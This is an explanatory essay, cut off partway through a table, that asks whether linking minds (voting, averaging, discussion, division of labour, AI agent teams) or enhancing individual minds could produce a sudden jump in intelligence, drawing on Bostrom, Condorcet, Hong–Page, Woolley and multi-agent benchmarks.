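# Linking Many Minds or Enhancing One: Could Connection Produce a Sudden Gain in Intelligence?

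## What is being compared, and what would count as a sudden gain

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems, whether the group is a jury, a laboratory or a whole economy. For about a century people have proposed ways to increase it, including a better encyclopaedia, computer networks and, lately, wires that would carry signals between brains. All of these are forms of linking, which means any arrangement by which separate minds exchange information and act on it, including ordinary conversation. The rival programme is individual enhancement, which raises a single mind's ability through genes, drugs, implants or added speed. Both programmes have supporters who think ability could rise abruptly, far beyond what the earlier trend would suggest.

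In 2008 the physicist Michael Nielsen made the case for linking minds in *Why Augmenting Collective Intelligence is Easier than Augmenting Individual Intelligence*. When he first heard of intelligence augmentation in the early 1990s, he pictured a person handing tasks to a machine, starting with multiplication and moving to harder things as computers improved. By 2008 he thought most of the progress had come instead from tools that draw on collective intelligence, and he would have given up his calculator before Google. He argues that people who work together must put their thoughts into symbols to share them. Software can process those symbols, but it has no comparable access to the state of a brain, so the more people communicate, the more material it has to work on. Google's search engine extracts information from the links people place between web pages and feeds it back to whoever is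 searching. Nielsen counts Google even though only one person at a time uses it, because he means any tool that depends in an essential way on collective intelligence. He says the argument also holds for literal groups, such as the contributors to Linux or Wikipedia.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, took a very different view in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). He looked for ways to produce many people who are very good at difficult problems, and put most of his hope in genetics. He thought an electrical link between two brains was worth trying, but doubted that it would bring much qualitative increase in philosophical problem-solving. He was also not much impressed by search engines, research cultures or git (software for merging programmers' changes to shared code). He argued that people cannot share, reproduce or debug thinking itself, because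 it is neither visible nor understood.

Nielsen and Benson-Tilsen both start from the fact that most thinking goes unexpressed. Nielsen concludes that software should work on the part people do express, while Benson-Tilsen concludes that this part leaves out what matters most. Nielsen compares how fast two kinds of tool improved over fifteen years of ordinary use, while Benson-Tilsen asks how far the best possible performance on the hardest problems can rise. Both would be right if collective tools kept getting better and cheaper but added little to the best performance on those problems.

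Hopes for linking minds are much older than either text. In the essays he collected as *World Brain* (1938), H. G. Wells called for a permanent encyclopaedia that specialists everywhere would keep up to date. Douglas Engelbart's 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect* proposed a research programme that treated a trained person and their language, tools and methods as one system, any part of which could be improved. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critical study of how AI researchers talk about general intelligence, places Engelbart in the collective tradition, though much of his report concerns a single worker at a screen. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge introduced the idea of a sudden break. His 1993 essay on the "technological singularity" listed several routes to superhuman intelligence, including large computer networks that might "wake up" together with their users, very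 close interfaces between person and machine, and biological improvement of the brain.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Much of the current vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes his definitions of three forms. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". The goal of linking minds is the collective form, while the goal of enhancing one mind is speed or quality.

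The forms suit different work. According to *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, Bostrom holds that a collective does best on tasks that can be split up and done in parallel, and that adding members or organising them better can improve it. Quality is harder to picture, so Bostrom compares it to the gap between humans and other animals, or between people with and without a particular mental capacity. The better mind does things that the other cannot, in practice, do at any speed. Bostrom uses "direct reach" for what a system can do as it stands. The forms have the same indirect reach, since each could eventually build the others. A dispute over linking and enhancement is therefore mostly about direct reach and which form could arrive first.

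The collective definition compares a system with "any current cognitive system". The largest of these is humanity, so the standard rises as humanity improves. Bostrom grants that human collective intelligence today could count as approaching superintelligence by Pleistocene standards. A civilisation that improved slowly could therefore become far more intelligent without ever qualifying at the time. The definition also doesn't require the gain to do any good. In a passage reproduced by the quotation site organism.earth, Bostrom notes that a more collectively intelligent society need not be better off, or even wiser.

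### Three meanings of "discontinuous"

A discontinuous gain is a rise in ability far larger than one would expect from the preceding trend or from the small change that caused it. This definition covers two separate claims, and writers on superintelligence often mean a third.

The claim about trends is the easiest to measure. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of technological history by a research group that studies the future of AI, expresses the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a quantity stood at $x_0$ at time $t_0$, had been growing at a rate $r$ per year, and stands at $x_1$ at time $t_1$, then on a linear trend the discontinuity in years is

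$$D = \frac{x_1 - x_0}{r} - (t_1 - t_0).$$

Suppose progress had been running at two units a year, the last reading was 600 units five years ago, and a new device now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of more than 100 years large. It calls a jump "robust" only if the researchers judge that it clearly departs from the earlier trend.

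Of the 38 trends that the researchers examined, 20 contained a jump of at least ten years, and 12 contained one that was both large and robust. Those shares are closer to an upper bound than to a typical rate because, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the search began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have been discontinuous. The number of jumps also depends heavily on the choice of trend line. Royal Navy ships of the line show eleven jumps in tonnage between 1637 and 1876 if one expects linear or exponential growth, but none of more than ten years if one fits a hyperbola.

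A hyperbola is a curve whose growth rate rises as the quantity grows, and it can become extremely steep without a break. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* distinguishes discontinuous progress from progress that is merely fast, and reports that world output over the last 10,000 years fits a hyperbolic pattern. Likewise, if each new member of a network of linked minds added more than the one before, collective ability could seem to explode while still following the same curve.

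Two of the survey's cases directly concern linking. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, increased the speed of sending a short message across the ocean by as much as 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate. Yet the researchers found no jump of even ten years in bandwidth multiplied by distance, a measure of how much information a line can carry and how far, across all telecommunications from 1840 to 2015. After the printing press, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43, so the press raised the rate of growth. AI Impacts also counts two jumps in output after the press, but its data points are fifty or a hundred years apart, so it is hard to say how sudden they were.

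A threshold is a value of some quantity, such as the number of links, at which a system's behaviour changes in kind or very steeply. A claim about thresholds therefore concerns cause and effect rather than timing. In another passage that organism.earth reproduces, Bostrom imagines a web-based system that has everything it needs for explosive growth "save for one crucial ingredient", and that begins growing explosively when the ingredient arrives. A threshold and a jump above the trend can each occur without the other. If the number of links passes the critical value slowly, over forty years, the rise in ability may take decades and look gentle on a graph. If somebody connected a billion people in a single year, ability might jump above its trend even though every new link contributed the same small amount.

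The remaining claim is that a new class of problems becomes solvable. Computer chess meets this test but not the one about trends. Between 1984 and 2018, chess machines went from losing to the world champion to beating him, yet the rating of the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress.

All-or-nothing scoring often produces this effect. If a task has ten steps that must all be right, raising accuracy on each step from 80 to 99 per cent raises success on the whole task from about 11 to about 90 per cent. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, cites research suggesting that some apparent leaps in AI ability come from the metric in this way. The practical change can still be real, since a single wrong step makes a proof invalid,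 but it gives no reason to think that anything abrupt happened inside the system.

### Baselines, and what the comparison holds equal

Anyone who claims that a group outperforms an individual has to say which individual. For example, five people might face a puzzle whose answer is easy to check once found. One of them solves such puzzles 50 per cent of the time and the other four each solve them 25 per cent of the time, so the average member's success rate is 30 per cent. If the five work separately and their successes are independent, at least one of them finds the answer about 84 per cent of the time. If they talk and the group succeeds 70 per cent of the time, it does better than both its average member and its best member, but worse than the same five people working separately.

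The average member is the right comparison for someone who must choose between a group and a person picked at random. The best member is the right one when that person can be identified beforehand; if the experimenter picks the best performer afterwards, that person's score partly reflects luck. Only a comparison with the same people working apart shows what the exchange itself contributed. Genewein and colleagues set their bar for superintelligence higher than these baselines, at the best that a large, well-coordinated human group could achieve, whether through its best individual or a subgroup of ideal size. For example, they imagine tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years.

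Even people in separate rooms are partly linked. *machine learning futures 6* (2016), a response to Bostrom's book, describes the difficulty of separating our collective intelligence from our individual intelligences, and reports an impression that Bostrom treats human intelligence only as an individual characteristic. *Unsocial Intelligence* contains the opposite reading, based on Bostrom's remark that the relevant comparison includes "the combined intellectual capability of all of humanity". His definition of collective superintelligence favours the second reading, but the difficulty remains whichever he meant. A person alone in a room still has language, arithmetic and schooling, all of which other people made. Comparing a group with its members working apart therefore measures the value of talking now, but not the value of what they had already learned from others.

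The result of a comparison can also depend on whether labour or time is held equal. Ten people working for an hour use as much labour as one person working for ten hours, but as much time as one person working for one hour, and the group may win one of these comparisons while losing the other. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists aggregation as one way groups outperform individuals: a large accounting firm can get through work faster than one accountant. That advantage is real, but it comes from using more labour. *Superintelligence 5* makes a stricter comparison, between ten people and one person running at ten times the speed. In a race to find a fact on the internet, the fast person finishes in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel finish only a little sooner than one, unless they find a clever way to complement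 each other. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a comparable fast mind could probably match a collective at anything, because it has no need to split the task and needs less communication. The obvious exception is diversity, since groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, though a fast mind could perhaps try different approaches in turn.

Comparisons involving wired brains and AI agents need the same care. Two connected brains contain twice the tissue of one, so the fair comparison is with two unconnected brains, or with one brain that has received comparable extra resources. For AI agents, total computation should be equal. Tools have to stay fixed as well. Genewein and colleagues point out that humans with better technology become more capable, and that in the extreme case people could match a superintelligence on any task by first building one. They rule this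 out by allowing their imaginary experts only the technology of 2010. When the question is which programme to fund, as it is for Benson-Tilsen, the comparison should hold cost equal.

### Number, link capacity and ability

For a given task and a given time, one can write a group's performance as

$$P = f(n, c, a),$$

where $n$ is the number of minds, $c$ is link capacity (how much usable information passes between two minds in a given time) and $a$ is individual ability. This is a simplification. Members differ in ability, and the pattern of who talks to whom can matter as much as the capacity of each link. But it gives the rival claims a common form. Linking raises $c$, or raises $n$ while keeping the minds in contact. Individual enhancement raises $a$. The contribution of the exchange itself is

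$$f(n, c, a) - f(n, 0, a),$$

the difference between the group and the same minds apart. It is negative for the five puzzle-solvers, who lose 14 percentage points by talking. A threshold in connectivity would appear as a steep stretch of $f$ when $c$ or $n$ changes slightly and $a$ stays put. A jump above the historical trend could come from any of the three quantities, or from several of them moving at once.

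These variables cannot always be changed independently. Genewein and colleagues suggest that, for a given amount of compute, the intelligence of coordinated AI systems may grow with the size of the population and the density of its interactions. With compute fixed, each additional agent leaves less for the others, and every message uses some of the rest. Raising $n$ or $c$ then lowers the effective $a$. People face a milder version of this tradeoff, because explaining their work to colleagues takes time away from doing it.

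## Pooling judgements: what voting, averaging and discussion add

The easiest way to join minds is to collect their answers. In a vote, each person submits a single choice, so link capacity is close to zero, and the voters never have to meet. In averaging, each person gives a number instead. Discussion also lets people exchange reasons and doubts, so they can change each other's minds before anyone combines their answers.

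### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that a majority can be far more reliable than its members. His theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each of $n$ voters (take $n$ to be odd) picks the correct answer with probability $p$. The voters are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority is then right with probability

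$$M(n,p) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

As the group grows, this probability rises towards 1 if $p$ is above one half and falls towards 0 if $p$ is below one half. In the second case, a single person is the best jury.

Suppose each voter is independently right 60 per cent of the time. With three voters, all three are right 21.6 per cent of the time and exactly two are right 43.2 per cent, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 11 voters the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time, and with 101 voters about 98 per cent. Large groups do well because chance errors mostly cancel. On average 60.6 of the 101 voters choose correctly, with a standard deviation of about 4.9, so the wrong answer wins only when the number of correct votes is at least about two standard deviations below that average.

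Adding voters brings a gradual gain, but under the theorem a large group's accuracy changes sharply when individual accuracy is near 50 per cent. With 1,001 voters, raising each voter's accuracy from 49 to 51 per cent raises the majority's from about 26 to about 74 per cent. Near $p = 1/2$ the slope of $M$ is roughly $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$, so one extra percentage point of individual accuracy adds about 8 points to the majority's accuracy in a group of 101 and about 25 points in a group of 1,001.

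This is a real threshold in individual ability. A larger group makes it steeper, but the group crosses it only when its members improve, and each of them may improve too little for anyone to notice. The clearest sudden gain in the theory of voting therefore comes from slightly enhancing individuals who already pool their votes. The effect is narrow. A group of 1,001 people who are each right 80 per cent of the time is already almost certain to be right, so it has almost nothing left to gain. People who do worse than a coin on a yes-or-no question usually have misleading evidence, and anyone who knew that could reverse their verdict. A majority vote also cannot produce the right answer if it is not on the ballot, however many people vote.

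### Why shared errors cap the gain

Averaging works similarly. If people's estimates have independent errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ estimates has an error variance of $\sigma^2/n$. In *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence*, Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues (2025) use this rule to describe flocks of homing pigeons as well as human crowds. The rule requires uncorrelated errors, but people who went to the same schools or read the same newspapers tend to make the same mistakes.

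If the errors of any two members have correlation $r$, the variance of the average becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr).$$

Effective group size is the number of fully independent members who would give the same accuracy. Setting this variance equal to $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$ gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r},$$

which approaches $1/r$ as the group grows.

| Members | Effective size, r = 0.01 | Effective size, r = 0.1 | Effective size, r = 0.3 |
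|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 3.3 |

At a correlation of 0.1, then, a crowd of any size is worth at most ten independent people, and the first hundred members supply nearly all of that. Halving the correlation to 0.05 would double this limit, but adding members cannot raise it. The same arithmetic applies to teams of AI agents built on one model.

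The formula is exact for averages and only a rough guide for votes, but correlation also makes Condorcet's threshold less sharp. On a standard model of correlated votes with $r = 0.1$, raising individual accuracy from 49 to 51 per cent raises the accuracy of even an enormous electorate by only about five percentage points, instead of nearly fifty. The sudden step therefore needs both a large group and almost complete independence, and real voters' judgements are rarely that independent.

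Pooling can work differently when members observe different things. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that animals spread over an area can together form a rough map of it, including patches that none of them has visited, because neighbouring places tend to be alike. The researchers distinguish improvements in degree, where a group does what an individual does with more resources, from improvements in kind, where it solves the problem by another method. Averaging many guesses about one quantity is an improvement in degree, while navigating by a map that no single member holds is closer to an improvement in kind.

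### Diversity against ability

If shared errors do so much harm, it might be better to choose members for their differences, even if they are somewhat less able. Lu Hong and Scott Page proved a version of this idea in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their model, solvers search a fixed set of candidate solutions. Each solver has a rule that leads from any starting solution to one at least as good, where that solver stops. When one member of a group gets stuck, another continues from the same solution, and the search ends when no member can improve the result.

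A small example shows how the theorem works. A problem has four possible solutions, worth 10, 20, 80 and 100. One type of solver can improve the 10 or the 20 to the 80 but can go no further. Starting from each solution equally often, that type averages 85. Another type can only improve the 80 to the 100, and averages 57.5. Five solvers of the better type still average 85, because they all get stuck at the 80. A pair with one solver of each type always reaches 100. If the pool contains many solvers of both types in equal numbers, the five best are all of the better type, while five drawn at random include both types 15 times out of 16 and average about 98.

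Hong and Page's proof works the same way. They assume that no single solver always finds the best solution, that one solver is uniquely the best on average, and that for every solution short of the best, someone in the pool can improve on it. As the pool grows, the group chosen for individual ability fills up with copies of the best solver, so its effective size is one. It loses to a large enough random group, which contains every approach needed to reach the best solution.

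The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised the result in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She gave a counterexample to the theorem as stated, in which solvers pass the problem back and forth for ever between equally good solutions. Requiring every solution to have a different value fixes this, but she objected more fundamentally that the repaired theorem is trivial, because it comes close to assuming that the diverse group will succeed and that clones of the best solver won't. Hong and Page had also run simulations in which random groups of solvers beat groups of top scorers at searching a ring of 2,000 positions with random values. Thompson attributed the random groups' advantage to the randomness of their selection rather than the diversity of their members.

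The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that diversity does explain the simulated result. He seems right, since ten identical solvers drawn at random would do no better than one of them. But when Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues varied how random the landscape was in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), they found that the advantage of diverse groups depended on it. On a wholly random landscape, a solver's success on one problem does not carry over to the next, so "ability" there is hardly expertise. Where neighbouring solutions have similar values, skill carries over and the best performers can form the better group.

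After Thompson's criticism, the theorem still has a modest use. It shows that ranking people individually is a poor way to choose a team when the top candidates all fail at the same point. It does not support the idea that a group can get past a point where every member is stuck, because it assumes that somebody in the pool can always take the next step. It also assumes that members recognise an improvement at once and share it without effort.

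### What two people gain by talking

*Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010) measured what happens when people do have to persuade each other. Pairs of people watched two displays that each lasted 85 milliseconds, one of which contained a patch with slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person privately chose which display it was, and if the two disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer. From many trials, the researchers estimated a sensitivity for each person and for the pair, based on how steeply the share of correct answers rose as the contrast increased.

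In the first experiment, with 15 pairs of similar ability, the pairs did significantly better than their better members. That was unusual, since earlier research had mostly found that groups rarely outperform their best member. The researchers compared four accounts of what the partners might be telling each other. The one that fitted all the data assumed that they shared how confident each of them was on that trial, and predicted a joint sensitivity of

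$$s_{\text{pair}} = \frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

For two equally good observers, this is about 1.41 times the sensitivity of either alone, exactly what averaging two independent measurements would give. The formula also predicts that a pair will do worse than its stronger member alone if the weaker one has less than about 41 per cent of the stronger one's sensitivity. At 20 per cent, the loss is about 15 per cent. The formula gives both partners' confidence equal weight, so a poor observer's mistaken confidence counts as much as a good observer's well-founded confidence.

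To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment with 11 pairs, in which they secretly added visual noise to one member's display. When the noise was unequal, pairs no longer outperformed their better member, and most of those below the 40 per cent line did worse. In a third experiment, 14 pairs could see each other's choices and learn afterwards who had been right, but could not discuss their confidence. They did no better than their better member. Another 11 pairs talked freely without ever learning the correct answers, and they still outperformed their better member.

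These are small samples on one laboratory task, but they isolate the effect of link capacity unusually well. Pairs did not improve when partners shared only their choices, and the whole improvement came from also sharing how confident they felt. In theory, a channel that also carried each person's raw visual evidence and its reliability would never leave a pair worse off, however much the partners differed in ability. This prediction comes from a model of how one brain combines sight with touch. Bahrami and colleagues rejected the model for their unequal pairs, though they could not rule out that partners shared this information and used it badly.

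The gain may not require conversation. *Does interaction matter?*, a follow-up study, describes an earlier finding that taking the more confident of two separate answers can also beat both members. A researcher can do this by recording confidence and comparing the answers afterwards, without any exchange between the two people. With or without conversation, the method fails when confidence is misleading. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* reports that in experiments by Koriat, pairs kept trusting confidence on questions where it was misleading, and did worse than one person alone.

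### Is there a general intelligence of groups?

A pair that is good at spotting faint patches might be bad at planning a journey. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) asked whether some groups are better than others at nearly everything. Individuals who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern in a single statistical factor called *g*. Woolley and colleagues looked for an equivalent factor in groups, which they called *c*.

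They tested 699 people. In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations, and then played draughts against a computer. One factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores on the initial tasks and predicted the draughts results with a correlation of 0.52. A second study of 152 groups, with two to five members each, found a factor of similar size. Across both studies, *c* correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the cleverest member (0.19). It correlated more strongly with how well members read emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and it was lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking (−0.41).

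Woolley and colleagues suggested that raising a group's intelligence might be much easier than raising a person's. That is close to Nielsen's argument for linking, but their design could not test it. A high score on the *c* factor means that a group does well across many tasks compared with other groups. It doesn't show whether the group's members would have done better working separately. The researchers also did not try to change turn-taking or social sensitivity to see whether performance changed.

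Other psychologists doubted the factor itself. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-analysed six published samples and found that it explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They thought that low effort by group members and clustered data might have inflated even this small share. Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, accepted that some groups do better in general but attributed this to their members' individual intelligence. In their three studies, with 312 people, individual IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups.

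*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed the field and found that Woolley and her collaborators had reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt had failed in part or completely. Across eight samples, *c* had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on a separate task. The correlation for members' average IQ was only 0.06 in the five samples with IQ data, but three earlier and broader meta-analyses had found a correlation of 0.28. About 80 per cent of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably.

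Woolley and her colleagues responded with more data. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and reported strong support for a general factor. How a group worked together predicted its collective intelligence best, followed by individual skill and the make-up of the group. Carnegie Mellon University, where two of the researchers worked, described the collaboration process as about twice as important as individual skill. The larger dataset addresses the complaint about small samples but not the one about independence, because Woolley and Thomas Malone, her 2010 co-author, both worked on the study.

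Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of tasks. Rowe and colleagues found that tasks taken from established IQ tests correlated with each other most strongly. This would help explain why Bates and Gupta, who relied on such tasks, found that individual intelligence accounted for almost all differences in group performance. *High-performing teams*, a later study, cites a review that found a single factor for well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles, but not for open-ended ones. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) divided group performance into collective memory, attention and reasoning. It is reasonable to believe that the way people work together affects results on many tasks, but the claim that this matters more than their individual ability rests heavily on one network of researchers.

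### Rosenberg's conversational swarms

Louis Rosenberg, who founded the company Unanimous AI, makes a much larger claim for discussion. He presents the method behind its Thinkscape platform as a possible path to collective superintelligence. Thinkscape splits a large group into small text chats and puts an AI agent in each. The agent summarises points from its chat and passes them to agents in other chats, which raise them as if they were ordinary contributions. Conversation works best among about four to seven people, and the agents are meant to let hundreds or thousands deliberate together without losing that advantage.

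His main evidence is an intelligence test reported in *Towards Collective Superintelligence* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024). Paid participants recruited through a commercial supplier took Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker picks the missing piece of a visual pattern from eight options. Thirty-five people working alone averaged 45.7 per cent. Groups of about 35, divided into seven chats of five with four minutes for each question, averaged 80.5 per cent, more than any of the 35 individuals scored. On the harder half of the test, individuals averaged 29.5 per cent and groups averaged 70.1 per cent.

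Rosenberg and colleagues convert the group score into an IQ of 128 by giving the average solo participant an IQ of 100 and measuring how many standard deviations above that average the groups scored. They are therefore treating the groups as one test-taker, on a scale built from 35 paid volunteers.

They also report a more informative baseline, a simulated vote. They repeatedly drew solo answer sheets at random, sorted them into small subgroups, and took the most popular answer in each subgroup and then the most popular across subgroups. This vote scored 64.1 per cent, or an IQ of 115 on the same scale. Counting votes therefore accounts for 18.4 of the 34.8 percentage points gained over the average person, slightly more than half, and the platform accounts for at most the remaining 16.4. An earlier graphical system from the same company produced a gain of 14 IQ points in 2019, about the same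 as the simulated vote's gain here.

Even the 16.4 points may not all come from conversation. Voting in two stages loses information, because a subgroup that splits three to two counts for as much as a unanimous one. Thinkscape also took into account how strongly people held their views, which the simulated vote did not, and the work on pairs suggests that using confidence alone can improve judgements a good deal. A fairer comparison would have asked the solo participants how sure they were and weighted their votes by their answers.

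Raven's puzzles also suit discussion unusually well, because a person who spots the rule can explain it and others can check it. In a group of 35, somebody will probably see the answer even to a hard question. Identifying that person in four minutes is useful, but it is different from finding an answer that no member could have found alone. Where nobody can check the answer at the time, the advantage looks smaller. In *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024), groups of 25 to 30 chose fantasy football players over 11 weeks and beat 66 per cent of the people who filled in a survey, so about a third of the individuals did as well or better. In *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study* (Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann, 2023), 241 people estimated the number of gumballs in a photograph.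 The group came closer than GPT-4, but GPT-4 was wrong by 42 per cent, so beating it is weak evidence of collective superintelligence.

Everyone who wrote the gumball study worked at Unanimous AI, as did three of the four people who wrote the other two papers, so replication by researchers with no stake in the product would be stronger evidence than another in-house result. The existing results are also far from Bostrom's standard for collective superintelligence, since Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that about three people in a hundred would match their groups on this one test. They expect larger gains from groups of hundreds or thousands. A larger group is more likely to include someone with a rare insight, but 35 people together already score 80 per cent on this test, which leaves little room to measure any improvement. Testing the larger claim would require problems that no member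 can solve alone, with the same people's confidence-weighted votes as the baseline.

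## Dividing a problem among many minds: speed-up, coordination cost and tests with AI agents

Firms and laboratories more often divide a large job among people and then combine the results, whereas voters and puzzle-solvers usually all work on the same question. Dividing the work can let a group finish a job that would take one person several lifetimes. The time saved depends on how much of the job people can do at the same time and on the coordination cost, which is the time and effort they spend communicating and making their parts fit together.

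### Amdahl's law and Brooks's channels

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors only speed up the part of a calculation that can run in parallel. The same arithmetic applies to people. If $n$ workers can share a fraction $p$ of a job evenly, and the rest has to happen in sequence, they finish faster than one worker by a factor of

$$S(n) = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}.$$

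Suppose a job would take one person 1,000 hours, and 950 of those hours can be divided among workers. Ten workers finish in 145 hours, which is 6.9 times as fast. A hundred workers finish in 59.5 hours, which is about 17 times as fast. The speed-up never exceeds 20, however many people join, because the other 50 hours can't be divided.

This curve flattens from the start and contains no jump. With 100 workers, the sequential part takes up 84 per cent of the total time, so individual enhancement helps the group most when it speeds up that part. Hiring another 100 people would cut the total from 59.5 hours to about 55, while doubling the speed of the one person who does the sequential part would cut it to 34.5. Reorganising the work can help even more. If people found a way to divide 99 per cent of the job instead of 95, the maximum speed-up would rise from 20-fold to 100-fold.

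Amdahl's law assumes that the size of the job is fixed. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson objected that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems, so the divisible part grows while the sequential part stays much the same. Likewise, a larger research community can investigate far more questions at once, even if it doesn't finish any single chain of reasoning sooner.

Neither calculation includes the effort of communicating. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, made this problem famous in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). If everyone in a group of $n$ has to coordinate with everyone else, there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred people form 4,950. Brooks concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because the newcomers need training and everyone has more colleagues to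 consult.

Adding this cost to the 1,000-hour job changes the result completely. If each worker has to spend one hour with every colleague, the time needed is

$$T(n) = 50 + \frac{950}{n} + (n-1)$$

hours, which is lowest at about 31 workers. They take 111 hours, a speed-up of nine. A hundred workers take 158.5 hours, slightly longer than ten workers would. Organisations avoid most of these meetings by dividing work into modules or routing communication through managers. A single coordinator reduces 4,950 channels to 99, but now has to spend 99 hours talking to people, and everyone else may have to wait.

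### Facts that a group holds but fails to use

Dividing a job also divides what people know about it. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus tested whether groups could combine such knowledge. Groups of four students had to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every student read all the facts, 83 per cent of groups chose the candidate the facts favoured. In other groups, each student read about only some of that candidate's strengths, so a rival looked better to most of them. Fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate, although their members together had all the facts.

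Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Probability explains part of the failure. If each of four people has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 76 per cent of the time and a fact known to only one comes up 30 per cent of the time. People also tend to defend the choice they arrived with. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012) and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the solution than groups whose members all had full information. It made no difference whether people met face to face or communicated by computer, which suggests that link capacity was not the main obstacle. The members could have told each other what they knew, but they couldn't tell which facts the others lacked.

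The Polymath project shows that a group dividing a problem can do much better. In early 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to look for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns complete lines in a many-dimensional version of noughts and crosses. He hoped the group could succeed without any one person having to think very hard. Gowers and Nielsen's *Massively Collaborative Mathematics* (2009) reports that 27 people wrote about 800 substantive comments in 37 days, and that by then Gowers was confident they had solved the core problem.

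Polymath had several advantages over a hidden-profile group. Participants posted partial ideas as soon as they had them, everyone could read the full record, and other mathematicians could check each step. The group also included two Fields Medal winners, Gowers and Terence Tao. Nobody knows how long the same people would have taken working separately.

A later Polymath project shows more clearly who contributed what. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other. A Polymath group reduced that gap to 4,680. James Maynard, also working alone, then found a different method that reduced it to 600, and the group used his method to reach 246. In this project, the group was very good at improving methods that others had found, but individuals found the methods that made the largest difference.

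### Why AI agents make a useful test

Human groups are hard to compare fairly with individuals because people differ, they remember problems they have already solved, and researchers cannot measure how much thinking each person has done. AI agents avoid most of these difficulties. An agent is a language model that repeatedly reads the situation, chooses an action such as a web search, and reads the result. Researchers can build a team from identical copies, give the team and a single agent the same amount of computation, record every message, and restart from the same point.

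The results do not transfer directly to people. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a team of them lacks much of the diversity that helps human groups. The single agent, unlike a person, can also use the whole team's budget to think for longer without getting tired.

### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the broadest of these comparisons. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, using nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5 families. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without checking them. In centralised teams, a coordinator assigned work and checked it. In decentralised teams, the members debated each other. Hybrid teams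 combined a coordinator with some direct contact between members.

Results varied widely across the six sets of tasks. The changes below are relative to the single agent, so the 80.8 per cent gain in finance is a rise in success from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent.

| Task | Single agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
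| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
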